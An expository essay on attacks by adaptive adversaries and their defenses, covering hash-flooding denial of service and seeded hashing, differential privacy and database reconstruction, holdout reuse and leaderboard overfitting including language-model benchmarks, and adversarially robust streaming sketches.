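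A hash table stores records under keys, such as names, in numbered slots. A hash function calculates a slot number from each key, so the program can go straight to that slot instead of searching the whole table. Two keys that get the same slot *collide*. Many programs keep a list of the keys in each slot and compare each new key with those already there to check for duplicates.

If there are as many slots as keys and the keys spread out well, the lists stay short, and adding *n* keys takes about *n* steps. If all the keys collide, the program compares the second key with one other, the third with two, and so on, for a total of *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, or about 4 billion for 90,000 keys.

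### From two seconds to two hours

Crosby and Wallach (2003), in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, tried this attack on Perl, whose hash function was public and the same in every copy. They searched for short strings that left the function's initial internal state unchanged. Joining such strings also leaves it unchanged, so the sequences of three made from 46 of them gave 97,336 keys with the same hash value. Finding enough strings to attack two versions of Perl took about an hour of computing.

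Perl 5.6.1 took almost two hours (6,506 seconds) to insert about 90,000 of these keys. Perl 5.8.0 had a different hash function and took less than two seconds to insert the same keys, but keys built for 5.8.0 slowed it down just as badly.

Crosby and Wallach also attacked Bro, a program that watches network traffic for signs of intrusion. Bro normally handled about 1,200 packets a second on their machine, but only 24 a second when the packets all collided. An attack at 16 kilobits a second, less than a dial-up modem can carry, made Bro drop 71% of its incoming traffic, and faster attacks raised this to 78%. An intruder could overload Bro this way to hide a second attack. Squid, a program that stores copies of web pages, slowed down much less, taking 14.6 minutes to load the colliding addresses and 10.6 minutes to load random ones.

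The problem was still common eight years later. *SipHash* (Aumasson and Bernstein, 2012) cites a December 2011 demonstration by Klink and Wälde in which 500 kilobytes of data kept a web server's processor busy for a minute.

### Drawing the hash function at random

Carter and Wegman (1977), in *Universal Classes of Hash Functions (Extended Abstract)*, had already proposed a defense, which is to pick the hash function itself at random from a large family. Their best-known family, for keys that are whole numbers, is

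*h*(*x*) = ((*ax* + *b*) mod *p*) mod *m*

Here *m* is the number of slots, *p* is a prime number larger than any key, and "mod" means the remainder after division. When the program starts, it picks *a* at random from 1 to *p* − 1 and *b* at random from 0 to *p* − 1.

For example, let *p* = 101 and *m* = 10. If the program draws *a* = 5 and *b* = 3, key 7 gives 38 and goes to slot 8. Key 23 gives 118, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 101, and goes to slot 7. If the program draws *a* = 89 and *b* = 3, the remainders are 20 and 30, so both keys go to slot 0.

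*High Speed Hashing for Integers and Strings* (Thorup, 2015) proves that any two different keys, fixed in advance, collide with probability below 1/*m*. In the proof, *q* and *r* are the two remainders after division by *p*. Every pair of different values of *q* and *r* comes from exactly one choice of *a* and *b*, because their difference determines *a*, and then *q* determines *b*. So in the example, whatever *q* is, *r* is equally likely to be any of the other 100 numbers. If *q* is 38, the keys collide only if *r* also ends in 8, which is true of 9 of those numbers. Each value of *q* has at most 10 values of *r* that cause a collision, and most have 9, so the overall chance is below 1 in 10.

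Adding up these chances shows that a new key collides on average with at most *n*/*m* of the *n* keys already in the table. Inserting 90,000 keys into 90,000 slots therefore takes at most about 45,000 comparisons on average, instead of 4 billion. The chance of needing at least a hundred times that average is at most 1%. These bounds hold for every set of keys, however carefully they were chosen.

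The guarantee holds only against an oblivious adversary, because the proof requires the program to draw *a* and *b* independently of the keys. Anyone who knows *a* and *b* can pick a slot and compute as many keys as they like that hash to it.

Crosby and Wallach recommended universal hashing, which uses families of hash functions with this property. They added one to Perl, and two test scripts ran within 10% of their usual speed.

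### What a running program gives away

Aumasson and Bernstein questioned whether a random seed was safe, because an attacker can often learn about collisions by watching the program. Looking up a key takes slightly longer if its slot already holds another key, and the attacker can repeat the request until the difference is measurable. Many languages also list a table's contents in order of hash value, and applications often pass these lists on to users.

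An attacker who finds one collision can sometimes use it to produce many more. Crosby and Wallach's preferred function splits a key into parts, multiplies each part by its own secret number and adds up the results. Suppose a table has 1,000 slots, keys have two parts, and the secret numbers are 599 and 314. The keys (3, 80) and (5, 73) give 26,917 and 25,917, so both go to slot 917. An attacker who notices this collision knows that adding 2 to the first part and subtracting 7 from the second doesn't change the slot. He can then find more keys that go to slot 917, such as (7, 66) and (9, 59), without knowing either secret number. With more collisions, he can solve for the secret numbers, up to multiples of the table size.

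The bound on the collision probability of two fixed keys still holds, but it doesn't cover keys that the attacker chooses after seeing which keys collide. Once he has seen two keys collide, he can choose a third that is certain to collide with them.

Aumasson and Bernstein designed SipHash, a hash function with a secret 128-bit key, for this situation. It is meant to stop an attacker who sees the hash values of any strings he chooses from predicting the hash value of any other string. Developers then don't need to worry about how much an application reveals through timing or the order of its lists. On one processor they tested, SipHash took 141 clock cycles to hash a 16-byte string, compared with 82 and 126 for two popular hash functions without this protection and 600 for MD5, an older cryptographic function. Donenfeld's *SipHash*, part of the Linux kernel's documentation, describes it as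 a replacement for some uses of older hash functions in the kernel.

The security of SipHash is unproven, unlike the 1/*m* bound. Aumasson and Bernstein believe it meets its goal because they tried many known kinds of attack without success, and they invited others to break weakened versions.

Even a perfect secret hash function doesn't stop an attacker from trying strings and keeping those that happen to collide. In a table with about *n* slots, he needs about *n* tries to find each string that lands in a given slot, so collecting *n* such strings takes about *n*² tries. With a million tries, he can collect only about a thousand colliding strings in a table of about a thousand slots. If he can predict the hash function, nearly every string he sends can collide.

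A secret key also doesn't help much if the function that uses it is weak. In April 2012 Python's developers added an option to mix a random 128-bit key into the language's hash function, but Aumasson and Bernstein showed that an attacker could efficiently calculate the key from two hash values.

### Seeds that went missing in Node.js

Node.js, a widely used program for running JavaScript on servers, relies on V8, Google's JavaScript engine. It typically handles all requests in one main loop, so a request that keeps the loop busy delays all the others.

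V8 got a random seed soon after the December 2011 disclosure, but for years many copies of Node.js did not benefit from it. V8's *About that hash flooding vulnerability in Node.js…* explains that the engine starts in under 3 milliseconds instead of more than 200 if it loads a ready-made snapshot of its memory. The snapshot contains hash tables built with a particular seed, so every copy of a release that included a snapshot had the same seed. The developers turned snapshots off for this reason, but turned them back on in 2015 after confusing the hash seed with the seed for JavaScript's random numbers. Nobody noticed the mistake until May 2017. V8 now picks a new seed after loading the snapshot and rebuilds the affected tables.

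*HashWick V8 Vulnerability* (Fedor Indutny, 2018) showed that an attacker could find the seed even when it was random. Indutny sent a test server keys that either did or did not collide with a known key in a four-slot table. Lookup times differed by only microseconds, so he repeated the same key many times in one request until he could measure the difference. Each result ruled out some seeds, and his laptop then checked all roughly one billion possible seeds in about a minute. The whole attack took a couple of minutes and about 2 gigabytes of requests. Indutny blamed the small seed and the weak hash function, and recommended SipHash.

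V8 later switched to a faster function, rapidhash, which mixes a seed with several constants. In the version that came with Node.js 24, every copy used the same constants. According to *CVE-2025-27209* (2025), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, an attacker could therefore generate collisions without knowing the seed. Node.js temporarily went back to its earlier function, and newer versions draw the constants at random when the program starts.

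Another flaw, CVE-2026-21717, came to light in 2026 and involved strings that look like numbers, such as "1234". V8 used the number itself as the hash value, with no seed, so the slot was the remainder after dividing by the table size. In a table with 32,768 slots, "1234" and "34002" share a slot because they differ by 32,768. Cheung, in *Developing a minimally HashDoS resistant, yet quickly reversible integer hash for V8*, reports that about 2 megabytes of such strings could stall even a powerful laptop for about half a minute. The attack worked on servers that read data in JSON, a text format common in web applications.

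### A scramble that V8 can undo

V8 could not switch number-like strings to SipHash because it recovers their numeric values from their stored hashes. For the string "1234", getting the number from the hash is faster than reading the text again. The new function therefore had to be reversible for anyone who knows the secret.

Cheung's team first tried multiplying by a secret odd number and adding a second secret number. This looks like Carter and Wegman's function but lacks the division by a prime. Without that division, two inputs that differ by 32,768 still differ by a multiple of 32,768 after the multiplication, so they land in the same slot whatever the secret numbers are.

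The function they adopted treats the number as 24 binary digits. Each round combines the top half of the digits into the bottom half, then multiplies by a secret odd number and keeps the last 24 digits. The multiplication spreads changes upward and the combining step spreads them downward, and V8 can reverse both. The team measured mixing by checking how close each output digit came to changing half the time when one input digit changed. On a scale from 0 (ideal) to 1,000 (no mixing), multiply-and-add scored 798. Across 50 random sets of secrets, two rounds scored up to 40 and three rounds at most 1.7, so they chose three. Speed on four benchmark suites changed by at most 0.2%.

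Good mixing doesn't prove that an attacker can't find collisions, as Cheung acknowledges. She calls the function only "minimally" resistant, and its protection depends on several assumptions:

- The attacker never sees hash values.
- He sends data from another machine, and noise from the network and the server makes timing attacks too expensive.
- The table also contains entries that he doesn't control, which makes collisions harder to plan.
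- The server limits the size and rate of requests.
- V8 clears out unused strings between requests, so collisions don't build up.

The assumption about timing is the most doubtful, since Indutny's attack overcame the noise by repetition. Such an attack would be harder now. Cheung's description of how V8 generates the secret multipliers implies at most about 52 bits of entropy, so a search at the speed of Indutny's laptop would take about nine years. But an attacker might use many machines or find a shortcut in the function's structure. The documentation of foldhash, another hash function that its developers call minimally resistant, warns against using it if you fear that people will study a long-running program to work out its random state.

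### Limiting the worst case by structure

A program needs no secret if it uses a data structure with no very slow case. A balanced tree keeps its keys in sorted order and rearranges itself as they arrive, so that no branch grows much longer than the others. In a red-black tree, a common type, searching 90,000 keys never takes more than about 33 comparisons.

| Inserting 90,000 keys | Keys chosen without knowing the seed | Keys chosen by someone who knows everything |
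| --- | --- | --- |
| Universal hash table, 90,000 slots | about 45,000 comparisons on average | about 4 billion |
| Red-black tree | at most about 3 million | at most about 3 million |

The tree's limit also holds against adaptive attackers, because the tree makes no random choices for them to discover. Aumasson and Bernstein agree that such structures avoid all the security problems they describe, but note that programmers see hash tables as simpler and faster. A hash table can also turn any long list into a balanced tree, as Java's standard hash table has done since 2014. An attacker who finds colliding keys then gains much less, provided the keys have an order the tree can use.

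An even simpler defense is to cap the amount of work. Bernstein's 1999 program for storing Internet address lookups stops searching a list after 100 entries. A cache can do this because it can fetch a lost entry again, but most applications have to keep everything they receive. They can still limit how much they accept at once. Express, a popular framework for Node.js, accepts at most 100 kilobytes per request by default, a twentieth of the data in the attack on number-like strings. If the delay grows with the square of the amount of data, that attack's half-minute stall would shrink to less than a tenth of a second.

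## How much noise protects data against questions that build on earlier answers?

Suppose a hospital lets researchers ask how many of its patients have some condition, without telling them which patients. Exact answers can still reveal whether a particular patient has it. If 213 patients have the condition, and 212 patients other than Bob have it, then Bob has it.

The hospital can hide Bob by adding a random number to each answer. A common choice is Laplace noise, whose probability density at *x* is proportional to e^(−|*x*|/*b*), where *b* is called the scale. With a scale of 10, the standard deviation is about 14, so a true count of 213 might come out as 204 or 229. Bob changes the count by only 1, so a single answer reveals very little about him.

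In the *averaging attack*, an attacker repeats the same question and averages the answers. If the hospital draws new noise every time, the positive and negative errors cancel. The average of *q* answers has a standard deviation of 14/√*q*, which is 1.4 after 100 answers and 0.14 after 10,000. With 10,000 answers, he can round the average to the nearest whole number and be right more than 99.9% of the time. He then does the same for the count without Bob and subtracts it from the first count.

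Fresh randomness helped the guard at the two gates because her position was the secret, and each new coin flip made knowledge of her old position useless. Here the secret is the data, which don't change, so each new draw of noise gives the attacker another independent look at them.

### What an answer costs

Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced *differential privacy*, a way to measure this leakage, in 2006. A system is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in one person's record, no set of outputs is more than e^ε times as likely with one dataset as with the other. The smaller ε is, the less anyone can learn about that person from the output.

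For a count with Laplace noise of scale *b*, ε is 1/*b*. Changing Bob's record moves the true count by at most 1, which changes |*x*|/*b* by at most 1/*b*, so the likelihood of every possible answer changes by a factor of at most e^(1/*b*). With a scale of 10, ε is 0.1 and the factor is about 1.105. An attacker who knows every other record and thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob has the condition can be at most 52.5% sure that he has it after seeing the answer.

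If the hospital answers a second question with independent noise, the two factors multiply, so the values of ε add up. This is still true if the attacker bases the second question on the first answer, because the factor has the same limit for every question he could ask.

| Answers with noise of scale 10 | Total ε | Most he can be sure about Bob, starting from 50% | Standard deviation of the average |
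| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | 52.5% | 14 |
| 10 | 1 | 73% | 4.5 |
| 50 | 5 | 99.3% | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | nearly 100% | 0.14 |

The third column gives an upper limit on how well any attack can do, and averaging the answers does worse than that limit. After 50 answers, the average is still off by about 2, which is too much to detect one person reliably. By 10,000 answers, the limit no longer rules out any attack, and averaging reveals Bob's condition.

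The guarantee comes from the *privacy budget*, a preset limit on the total ε. The system stops answering when it reaches that limit. A hospital with a budget of 1 can answer ten questions with noise of scale 10, or a thousand with noise of scale 1,000. The larger noise might be acceptable for a national database of millions of people, but it would make answers about a single ward useless. The hospital also can't restore the budget by changing a key, because the answers it has already given still describe the same patients.

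Many organizations find these terms hard to accept. In *When the Signal is in the Noise*, Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues (2018) observe that practitioners must often add a lot of noise and sharply limit the number of questions. Choosing a budget and implementing the method correctly are also difficult.

### Rebuilding a database from noisy counts

An attacker can combine answers to different questions, so refusing to answer the same question twice isn't enough to protect the data. Dinur and Nissim showed this in 2003 with a *reconstruction attack*, which recovers nearly everyone's secret from noisy counts.

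Suppose a database records whether each of 10,000 people has a condition. Half of them do, and every answer the database gives is off by at most 5. An attacker asks how many people have the condition in each of 8,000 groups, tossing a coin for each person to decide who is in each group. He then looks for a list of 10,000 yes-or-no values that fits every answer to within 5.

The true list fits every published answer to within 5. If another list is wrong about 1,600 people, some of its mistakes cancel in a random group, but its count still typically differs from the true one by about 20, or by much more if most of the mistakes go in the same direction. Both counts can be within 5 of the published answer only if they differ by at most 10, which happens at most about 40% of the time. The chance that this list fits all 8,000 answers is therefore at most about 0.4⁸⁰⁰⁰. There are only 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible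 lists, so probably none with 1,600 or more mistakes fits, and whatever list the attacker finds is right about at least 84% of the people.

Trying every list would take far too long, but the attacker can find a good fit quickly with a standard method called linear programming if he allows values between 0 and 1 and then rounds the results. Dinur and Nissim proved that, for a database of *n* people, this works whenever the noise is much smaller than √*n*, which is 100 here. Noise of about that size is often tolerable, since chance alone puts the count off by about 50 if the 10,000 people are a random sample of a country. But it isn't enough for unlimited questions, because averaging can remove noise of any size. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* quotes a textbook's summary that "overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy privacy."

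The discovery led directly to differential privacy. *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (Cohen and Nissim, 2018) reports that the US Census Bureau chose differential privacy for the 2020 census largely because it realized that its older methods might be vulnerable to practical reconstruction attacks.

### Giving the same question the same noise

Diffix, a commercial system from Aircloak, tried to allow unlimited questions with little noise. It computes part of the noise from the wording of each condition in a question and a secret value, so an attacker who repeats the question gets the same noise and can't average it away. It computes another part from the exact set of people who match. Each condition adds one layer of each type, and each layer has a standard deviation of 1, so a question with three conditions gets noise with a standard deviation of about 2.4. Diffix also suppresses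 very small counts.

Gadotti and colleagues found that attackers can use Diffix's noise to infer a person's private traits. An attacker who knows five facts that together fit only Bob can ask two questions about groups that are identical unless Bob has the trait of interest. If the groups are identical, most of the noise cancels when the attacker subtracts one answer from the other. If only one group includes Bob, all the noise that depends on the group changes. The standard deviation of the difference is about 1.4 in the first case and 3.5 in the second, so the attacker can tell from a few such pairs of questions whether Bob has the trait.

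On an artificial dataset chosen to suit the attack, this method was 89.4% accurate with five known facts. A second attack added dummy conditions to the questions to get fresh noise. On four real datasets, it inferred a private trait for at least 93% of the people, with 93.3% to 97.1% accuracy. It used a median of 304 questions per person. A version limited to 32 questions per person still inferred the trait for 55.4% of people with 91.7% accuracy, so a loose limit on questions would not have stopped the attack.

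Cohen and Nissim used Dinur and Nissim's attack against Diffix in a bounty program that Aircloak ran from December 2017 to May 2018. They tried to learn which loans in a table of real loans from a Czech bank had a particular status. Diffix adds noise for every condition in a question, so listing a random group person by person would have made the answer too noisy to use. Cohen and Nissim instead picked out an effectively random group with a short arithmetic rule on customers' ID numbers. They asked 3,500 questions about each of four ranges of customers, containing 73 to 142 people, and recovered every loan's status in all four. The noise had a standard deviation of 4 for the first range. With Laplace noise of that size, each answer would have had an ε of about 0.35, for a total of over 1,200 across 3,500 answers.

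The attack needed a list of customer IDs, although a simulation suggested that an attacker could recover most of the IDs the same way. Aircloak said it had fixed the flaws, but Cohen and Nissim had not checked this. *Diffix Elm* (2022) describes a later, simpler version that doesn't let the analyst choose which people to count. The paper still discusses a reconstruction risk for tables with randomly assigned identifiers, whose random characters can be used to pick out groups.

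Such attacks led to improvements in Diffix, but each round of fixes covered only known attacks. Researchers have since automated the search for new ones, in systems such as *QuerySnout* (2022) and *QueryCheetah* (2024). Gadotti and colleagues nevertheless think a system without a proof can be adequate in many settings if its operators combine several safeguards and keep records that they can audit.

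### Accuracy from nothing

Scientists can accidentally run a version of this attack on themselves. A machine-learning researcher normally sets aside some data, called a *holdout set* or test set, and measures a finished model on it. The score fairly estimates how well the model will do on new data only if the researcher built the model without any information from the holdout set. In practice, researchers test many models on the same holdout set, and each score influences what they try next.

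Suppose the holdout set has 1,000 yes-or-no questions with random answers, so no model can have a true accuracy above 50%. A researcher submits 1,000 models that also guess at random. Their scores average about 50%, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points, and the best of them probably scores about 55%. Reporting only that score would be misleading, but statisticians know how to correct for choosing the best of 1,000 attempts.

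Now suppose she keeps the roughly 500 models that scored above 50% and has them vote on each question. Each is right about 51.3% of the time on the holdout set, an advantage that comes entirely from the selection. A majority vote of 500 models with that advantage is right about 71% of the time on the holdout set, but still 50% of the time on new questions. Finding a single random guesser that scored 71% would take more than 10⁴⁰ attempts, so a correction for 1,000 attempts, or for 1,001 counting the vote, is far too small.

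Only the last submission, the vote, depended on earlier scores. Those 1,000 scores had already revealed a good deal about the correct answers in the holdout set, and the vote used that information.

### Thresholdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, used differential privacy to limit this leakage. If no answer depends much on any single record in the holdout set, a researcher can't learn enough of the set's quirks to fit a model to them. The same limit protects the privacy of the people in the data and keeps the models' scores accurate.

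Their algorithm, Thresholdout, stands between the researcher and the holdout set. It has a threshold *T*, a noise level σ and a budget *B*. At the start it adds Laplace noise of scale 2σ to the threshold. When the researcher submits a model, it works as follows:

1. If the budget is used up, it refuses to answer.
2. Otherwise it compares the model's average score on the training set, which the researcher can see, with its average on the holdout set.
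3. If the gap is below the threshold, plus fresh noise of scale 4σ, it returns the training score.
4. If the gap is larger, it returns the holdout score with noise of scale σ, reduces the budget by one, and draws new noise for the threshold.

For example, suppose *T* is 4 percentage points, and ignore the noise. If a model scores 72% in training and 71% on the holdout set, the answer is 72%, and the researcher learns only that the two scores are close. If it scores 72% and 60%, the answer is near 60%, which uses one unit of the budget. Someone whose models rarely overfit can therefore ask a huge number of questions.

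To test Thresholdout, Dwork and colleagues generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records, each with 10,000 attributes and a label set by coin flip. A simulated analyst picked the 500 attributes that seemed most related to the labels in the training set, kept only those whose relationship also held in the holdout set, and combined them into a classifier. With an ordinary holdout set, the classifier's reported accuracy was over 63% on both sets, while its true accuracy was 50%. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed within about 4 percentage points of the true accuracy. When 20 of the attributes were related to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

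This result concerns one analyst with one strategy, and the version of Thresholdout in the experiment used different noise and looser settings than the proof requires. The proof covers every strategy but requires a very large holdout set. With a budget of 10, the theorem requires about 17 million holdout records for a 95% chance that 1,000 answers are all within 10 percentage points of the truth. Giving each question its own fresh set of 530 records would achieve the same with 530,000. The theorem does better when there are many more questions, because its requirement grows only with the logarithm of their number. A million questions would require about 28 million records under the theorem and about 875 million with separate sets. Dwork and colleagues write that the values in their proof are not meant for direct use.

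### About *n*² questions

Thresholdout can answer so many questions because most of its answers give the analyst almost no new information. The limit is much lower if every answer has to come from the hidden data. With *n* random records, a simple average is accurate for a number of questions that grows exponentially with *n*, provided the analyst chooses them all in advance. If she can choose each question after seeing earlier answers, known practical methods handle roughly *n*² questions, ignoring constants and logarithms, or on the order of 100 million for 10,000 records.

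The *n*² comes from the way ε adds up. If an answer may be off by, say, 1% of *n*, the noise can be proportional to *n*, so each answer uses an ε proportional to 1/*n*. Simply adding these for *k* answers gives a total proportional to *k*/*n*. But if the designer accepts a tiny probability that the privacy limit fails, the total grows only with √*k*, as long as each answer's ε is small. The total therefore stays moderate until *k* is about *n*².

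Efficient algorithms, meaning those whose computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the data, can't raise this limit much. Hardt and Ullman first showed that no efficient method can answer about *n*³ adaptive questions. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered that number to about *n*², which matches what known methods achieve. This result assumes that secure encryption is possible and that each record has enough attributes.

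The proof uses a technique for catching film pirates. A company streams a series and hides different marks in each subscriber's copy. Some subscribers combine their copies and publish the result. The company chooses the marks for each episode after seeing the pirated version of the last one, which lets it identify the pirates one by one, however they mix their copies.

In the proof, the pirates are the *n* records in the sample, and the company is the analyst. Her questions use encryption so that the algorithm can read only the marks of the records it holds. The algorithm has to use those marks to answer accurately, and after about *n*² answers she knows almost exactly which records are in the sample. This breaks privacy, and it also lets her ask a question on which the sample is unrepresentative, which the algorithm gets wrong. Steinke and Ullman conclude that an efficient method for arbitrary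 adaptive questions may as well be differentially private.

A method with unlimited computing time can answer exponentially many adaptive questions, unless each record has around *n*² attributes. The analyst in the proof also knows the population that the sample came from, which a real researcher would not.

(Differential privacy can protect an algorithm's own random choices as well as its data, as Woodruff and Zhou (2026) describe in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*.)

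### Do real leaderboards overfit?

Public leaderboards can show false progress because they often rank models by their scores on the same test set for years, but the evidence from older competitions is mostly reassuring. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) reports that a study of more than 100 Kaggle competitions found little sign of severe overfitting. When researchers collected new test images for well-known vision benchmarks, absolute accuracy changed, but the models' relative progress largely held up.

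Blum and Hardt offered an explanation in 2015. They designed a leaderboard called the Ladder, which publishes a new score only if a model beats the previous best by a clear margin. Most submissions then reveal only that the model fell short of that margin, and the test set needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Researchers who respond only to convincing improvements behave as if they were using the Ladder, even if the leaderboard publishes every score.

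Allouah and Duchi question whether this explanation still applies to language models, which people compare on many tasks at once. A model that isn't the best overall can be the best for someone who cares mostly about coding, so many more submissions can set some kind of record. They prove that the test set size needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of criteria, up to about √*k* for *k* submissions. This is the same *n*² limit, and it is reached with a number of criteria proportional to log *k*.

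Allouah and Duchi also attacked stored results from four language-model benchmarks, using a version of the voting trick. Each submission was a router, a rule that sends every prompt to one of two existing models, chosen at random in advance. A final router followed the majority of the routers the feedback had favored. They counted how often it came first on the reused test questions but not on questions they had held back.

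| Benchmark | False winners when only new records in the overall score are visible | False winners when per-task scores are visible for every model that no earlier one beats across the board |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HELM Capabilities | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 61.2% | 100% |

The final router never came first on the held-out questions. But the attack took 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the others, all designed to exploit the feedback. Allouah and Duchi say it is still an open question how often ordinary development runs into this problem, though they note that the commercial value of a high rank gives companies a reason to game the tests.

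A leaderboard can also overstate the top model's score when nobody adapts to earlier results, since the top model has usually been lucky as well as good. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this effect on 14 language-model benchmarks by resampling the tasks and ranking the models again. They found that luck inflated the top score by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the two leaders among 173 models scored 79.2%, and correcting for luck reduced this to 78.3%. The data could not clearly separate the top 13 models from one another.

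The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated 0.9-point inflation. Xu and colleagues tested their correction by ranking models on half of the tasks and scoring them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. Keeping the test set private would not remove the inflation, but adding tasks would reduce it. Under their approximation, the inflation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so lowering it from 0.9 points to 0.3 would take about 4,500 tasks instead of 500.

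## What happens to a randomized algorithm when its inputs depend on its past outputs?

A hospital can add noise to its answers to protect its data. A program that summarizes a large stream of data may need to protect its random draw, even when the data isn't secret. The program's answers can reveal the draw, and an attacker who learns it can make the next answer wrong.

A network operator may want to measure how unevenly traffic falls across addresses, since a sudden concentration may signal trouble. A common measure is the *squared length* of the list of packet counts, which is the sum of their squares. A hundred packets sent to a hundred different addresses give 100, while a hundred sent to one address give 10,000. Computing this exactly takes a counter for every address. Ben-Eliezer, Jayaram and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms*, note that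 any deterministic program needs memory proportional to the number of possible addresses even to approximate it.

A *sketch* is a small random summary that replaces the full list. Alon, Matias and Szegedy designed the best-known one in the 1990s. The program draws a random sign, +1 or −1, for each address. Whenever a packet arrives, the program adds the sign of the packet's address to a single counter. If *x* is the list of counts and *s* the list of signs, the counter holds *s*₁*x*₁ + *s*₂*x*₂ + …, and its square is the estimate.

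For the counts (3, 1, 2), the true squared length is 9 + 1 + 4 = 14. Depending on the signs, the counter ends at ±6, ±4, ±2 or 0, so the estimate is 36, 16, 4 or 0 with equal probability, which averages to 14. The estimate is correct on average for any counts, because squaring the counter gives the sum of the squares plus cross terms such as 2*s*₁*s*₂*x*₁*x*₂, which are as likely to be negative as positive. Averaging the estimates from 800 independent counters gives a standard deviation of at most 5% of the true value, however many addresses there are.

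The cross terms cancel on average only if the signs are independent of the data. The guarantee therefore covers only oblivious adversaries.

### Reading the signs

Take a sketch with one counter and four coordinates, and suppose the program has drawn the signs (+1, −1, +1, −1). The attacker can set the coordinates and read the estimate, but can't see the signs. He sets the first coordinate and one other to 1. If their signs agree, the counter is 2 or −2 and the estimate is 4. If they differ, the estimate is 0.

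| Input | True squared length | Estimate | What the attacker learns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 | Signs 1 and 2 differ |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 4 | Signs 1 and 3 agree |
| (1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 0 | Signs 1 and 4 differ |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 4 | 16 | |

After three tests, the adversary knows all the signs, except that they might all be reversed. Reversing them would change the counter from 4 to −4, but the estimate would still be 16. With a million coordinates, 999,999 tests would let him make the estimate a million times the true value. He can also hide data by putting 1,000 on each of the first two coordinates, which leaves the counter at 0 while the true squared length is 2 million.

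This attack requires removing data between tests, but Ben-Eliezer and colleagues found one that only adds data. With one counter, it works roughly like this. The attacker inserts the same item ten times, and the sketch correctly estimates 100. He then inserts a new item, which changes the estimate to 121 or 81. If the estimate rose, he moves on to another new item. If it fell, he first inserts that item again, which lowers the estimate to 64. Each new item moves the counter either 1 away from zero or 2 toward it, with equal probability. After about 20 new items the counter is near 0 on average, although the true squared length has risen to about 150. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues prove that a similar attack works on a sketch with any number of counters, as long as there are enough different items. With probability at least 9/10, the estimate falls below half the true value after a number of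 insertions proportional to the number of counters.

Random samples have a similar weakness. Woodruff and Zhou describe an attack on a program that keeps each number it receives with some small probability. The attacker first submits 0.5, then always submits the midpoint of the remaining range. If the program keeps a number, all his later numbers are larger, and otherwise they are all smaller. In the end, every number in the sample is smaller than every number outside it, so the sample's median is not a useful estimate of the stream's median. But each step needs another binary digit, so this version of the attack quickly exceeds the precision of ordinary 64-bit numbers. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues cite a result that a somewhat larger sample makes random sampling safe against adaptive adversaries.

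This kind of feedback can arise without malice. Hardt and Woodruff (2012), in *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?*, repeat the example of a grocery store that uses a sketch to estimate its best-selling products. The store changes its stock in response, which changes what customers buy and so the sketch's next input. Likewise, an operator who tries hundreds of small routing changes and keeps each one that lowers the estimated concentration follows nearly the same steps as the attacker. She may end up with a low estimate but traffic that is no more even than before.

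### Answers that rarely change

An obvious fix is to use a new sketch for every answer. *On the Robustness of CountSketch to Adaptive Inputs* (2022) calls this trivial, since memory grows in proportion to the number of answers. A million answers would need a million sketches, all running from the start, because a sketch started later would miss the earlier data.

Ben-Eliezer and colleagues noticed that a program may need to change its answer only rarely. If data are only added, the squared length never falls, and over a million packets it grows from 1 to at most 10¹². An operator who accepts an error of about 10% can leave the published figure alone until it is off by more than that, which can happen only about 290 times over that range.

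Their first method, *sketch switching*, runs about 290 independent sketches on the same data, with one active at a time. The program compares the active sketch's estimate with the published figure and leaves that figure unchanged as long as the two are close. When they differ too much, the program publishes the active sketch's estimate, retires that sketch and activates the next.

To see why this is safe, we can treat the attacker as a fixed rule that chooses each input from what he has seen so far. While the display shows 1,000, he sees nothing new, so his rule already determines every input he will send until the display changes. Nothing he has seen depends on the active sketch, so those inputs are independent of its signs and the ordinary guarantee for fixed data applies. Publishing the sketch's estimate may reveal something about its signs, but by then the program no longer uses them.

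The program can also restart retired sketches on the rest of the stream. If the length has grown a thousandfold by the time a sketch is used again, leaving out the early data alters the squared length by at most about 0.2%. Growth that large takes about 145 changes, so about 145 sketches are enough for a stream of any size.

The second method, *computation paths*, uses one sketch but makes its failures extremely rare. The attacker's inputs depend only on the answers he sees, so each possible sequence of answers leads to one stream. If the answer changes at most 290 times in a million steps, and always to one of 290 rounded values, there are fewer than 10²⁵⁰⁰ sequences. A sketch that fails on any fixed stream with probability 10⁻²⁵⁰² therefore has at most a 1% chance of failing on even one of these streams. The sketch's memory grows only with the number of digits in that probability, so it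 needs roughly 1,250 times as much memory as a sketch with a 1% failure rate on one stream. Sketch switching uses less memory in this example, but computation paths can be better when the operator wants a tiny chance of failure anyway.

Hassidim, Kaplan and colleagues took a third approach in *Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms via Differential Privacy* (2020). Their program runs many copies of a sketch and publishes a combination of their estimates, with noise. It protects each copy's random signs as the hospital's database protects one patient's record. Differential privacy limits how much any one copy's signs can affect what the attacker sees, so he can't learn enough to make most of the copies wrong. The number of copies grows only with the square root of the number of changes, for the same reason that noisy answers allow about *n*² adaptive questions. Ignoring other factors, a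 million changes would need about a thousand copies instead of a million. Kaplan and others later proved that the square root is the best possible for some problems.

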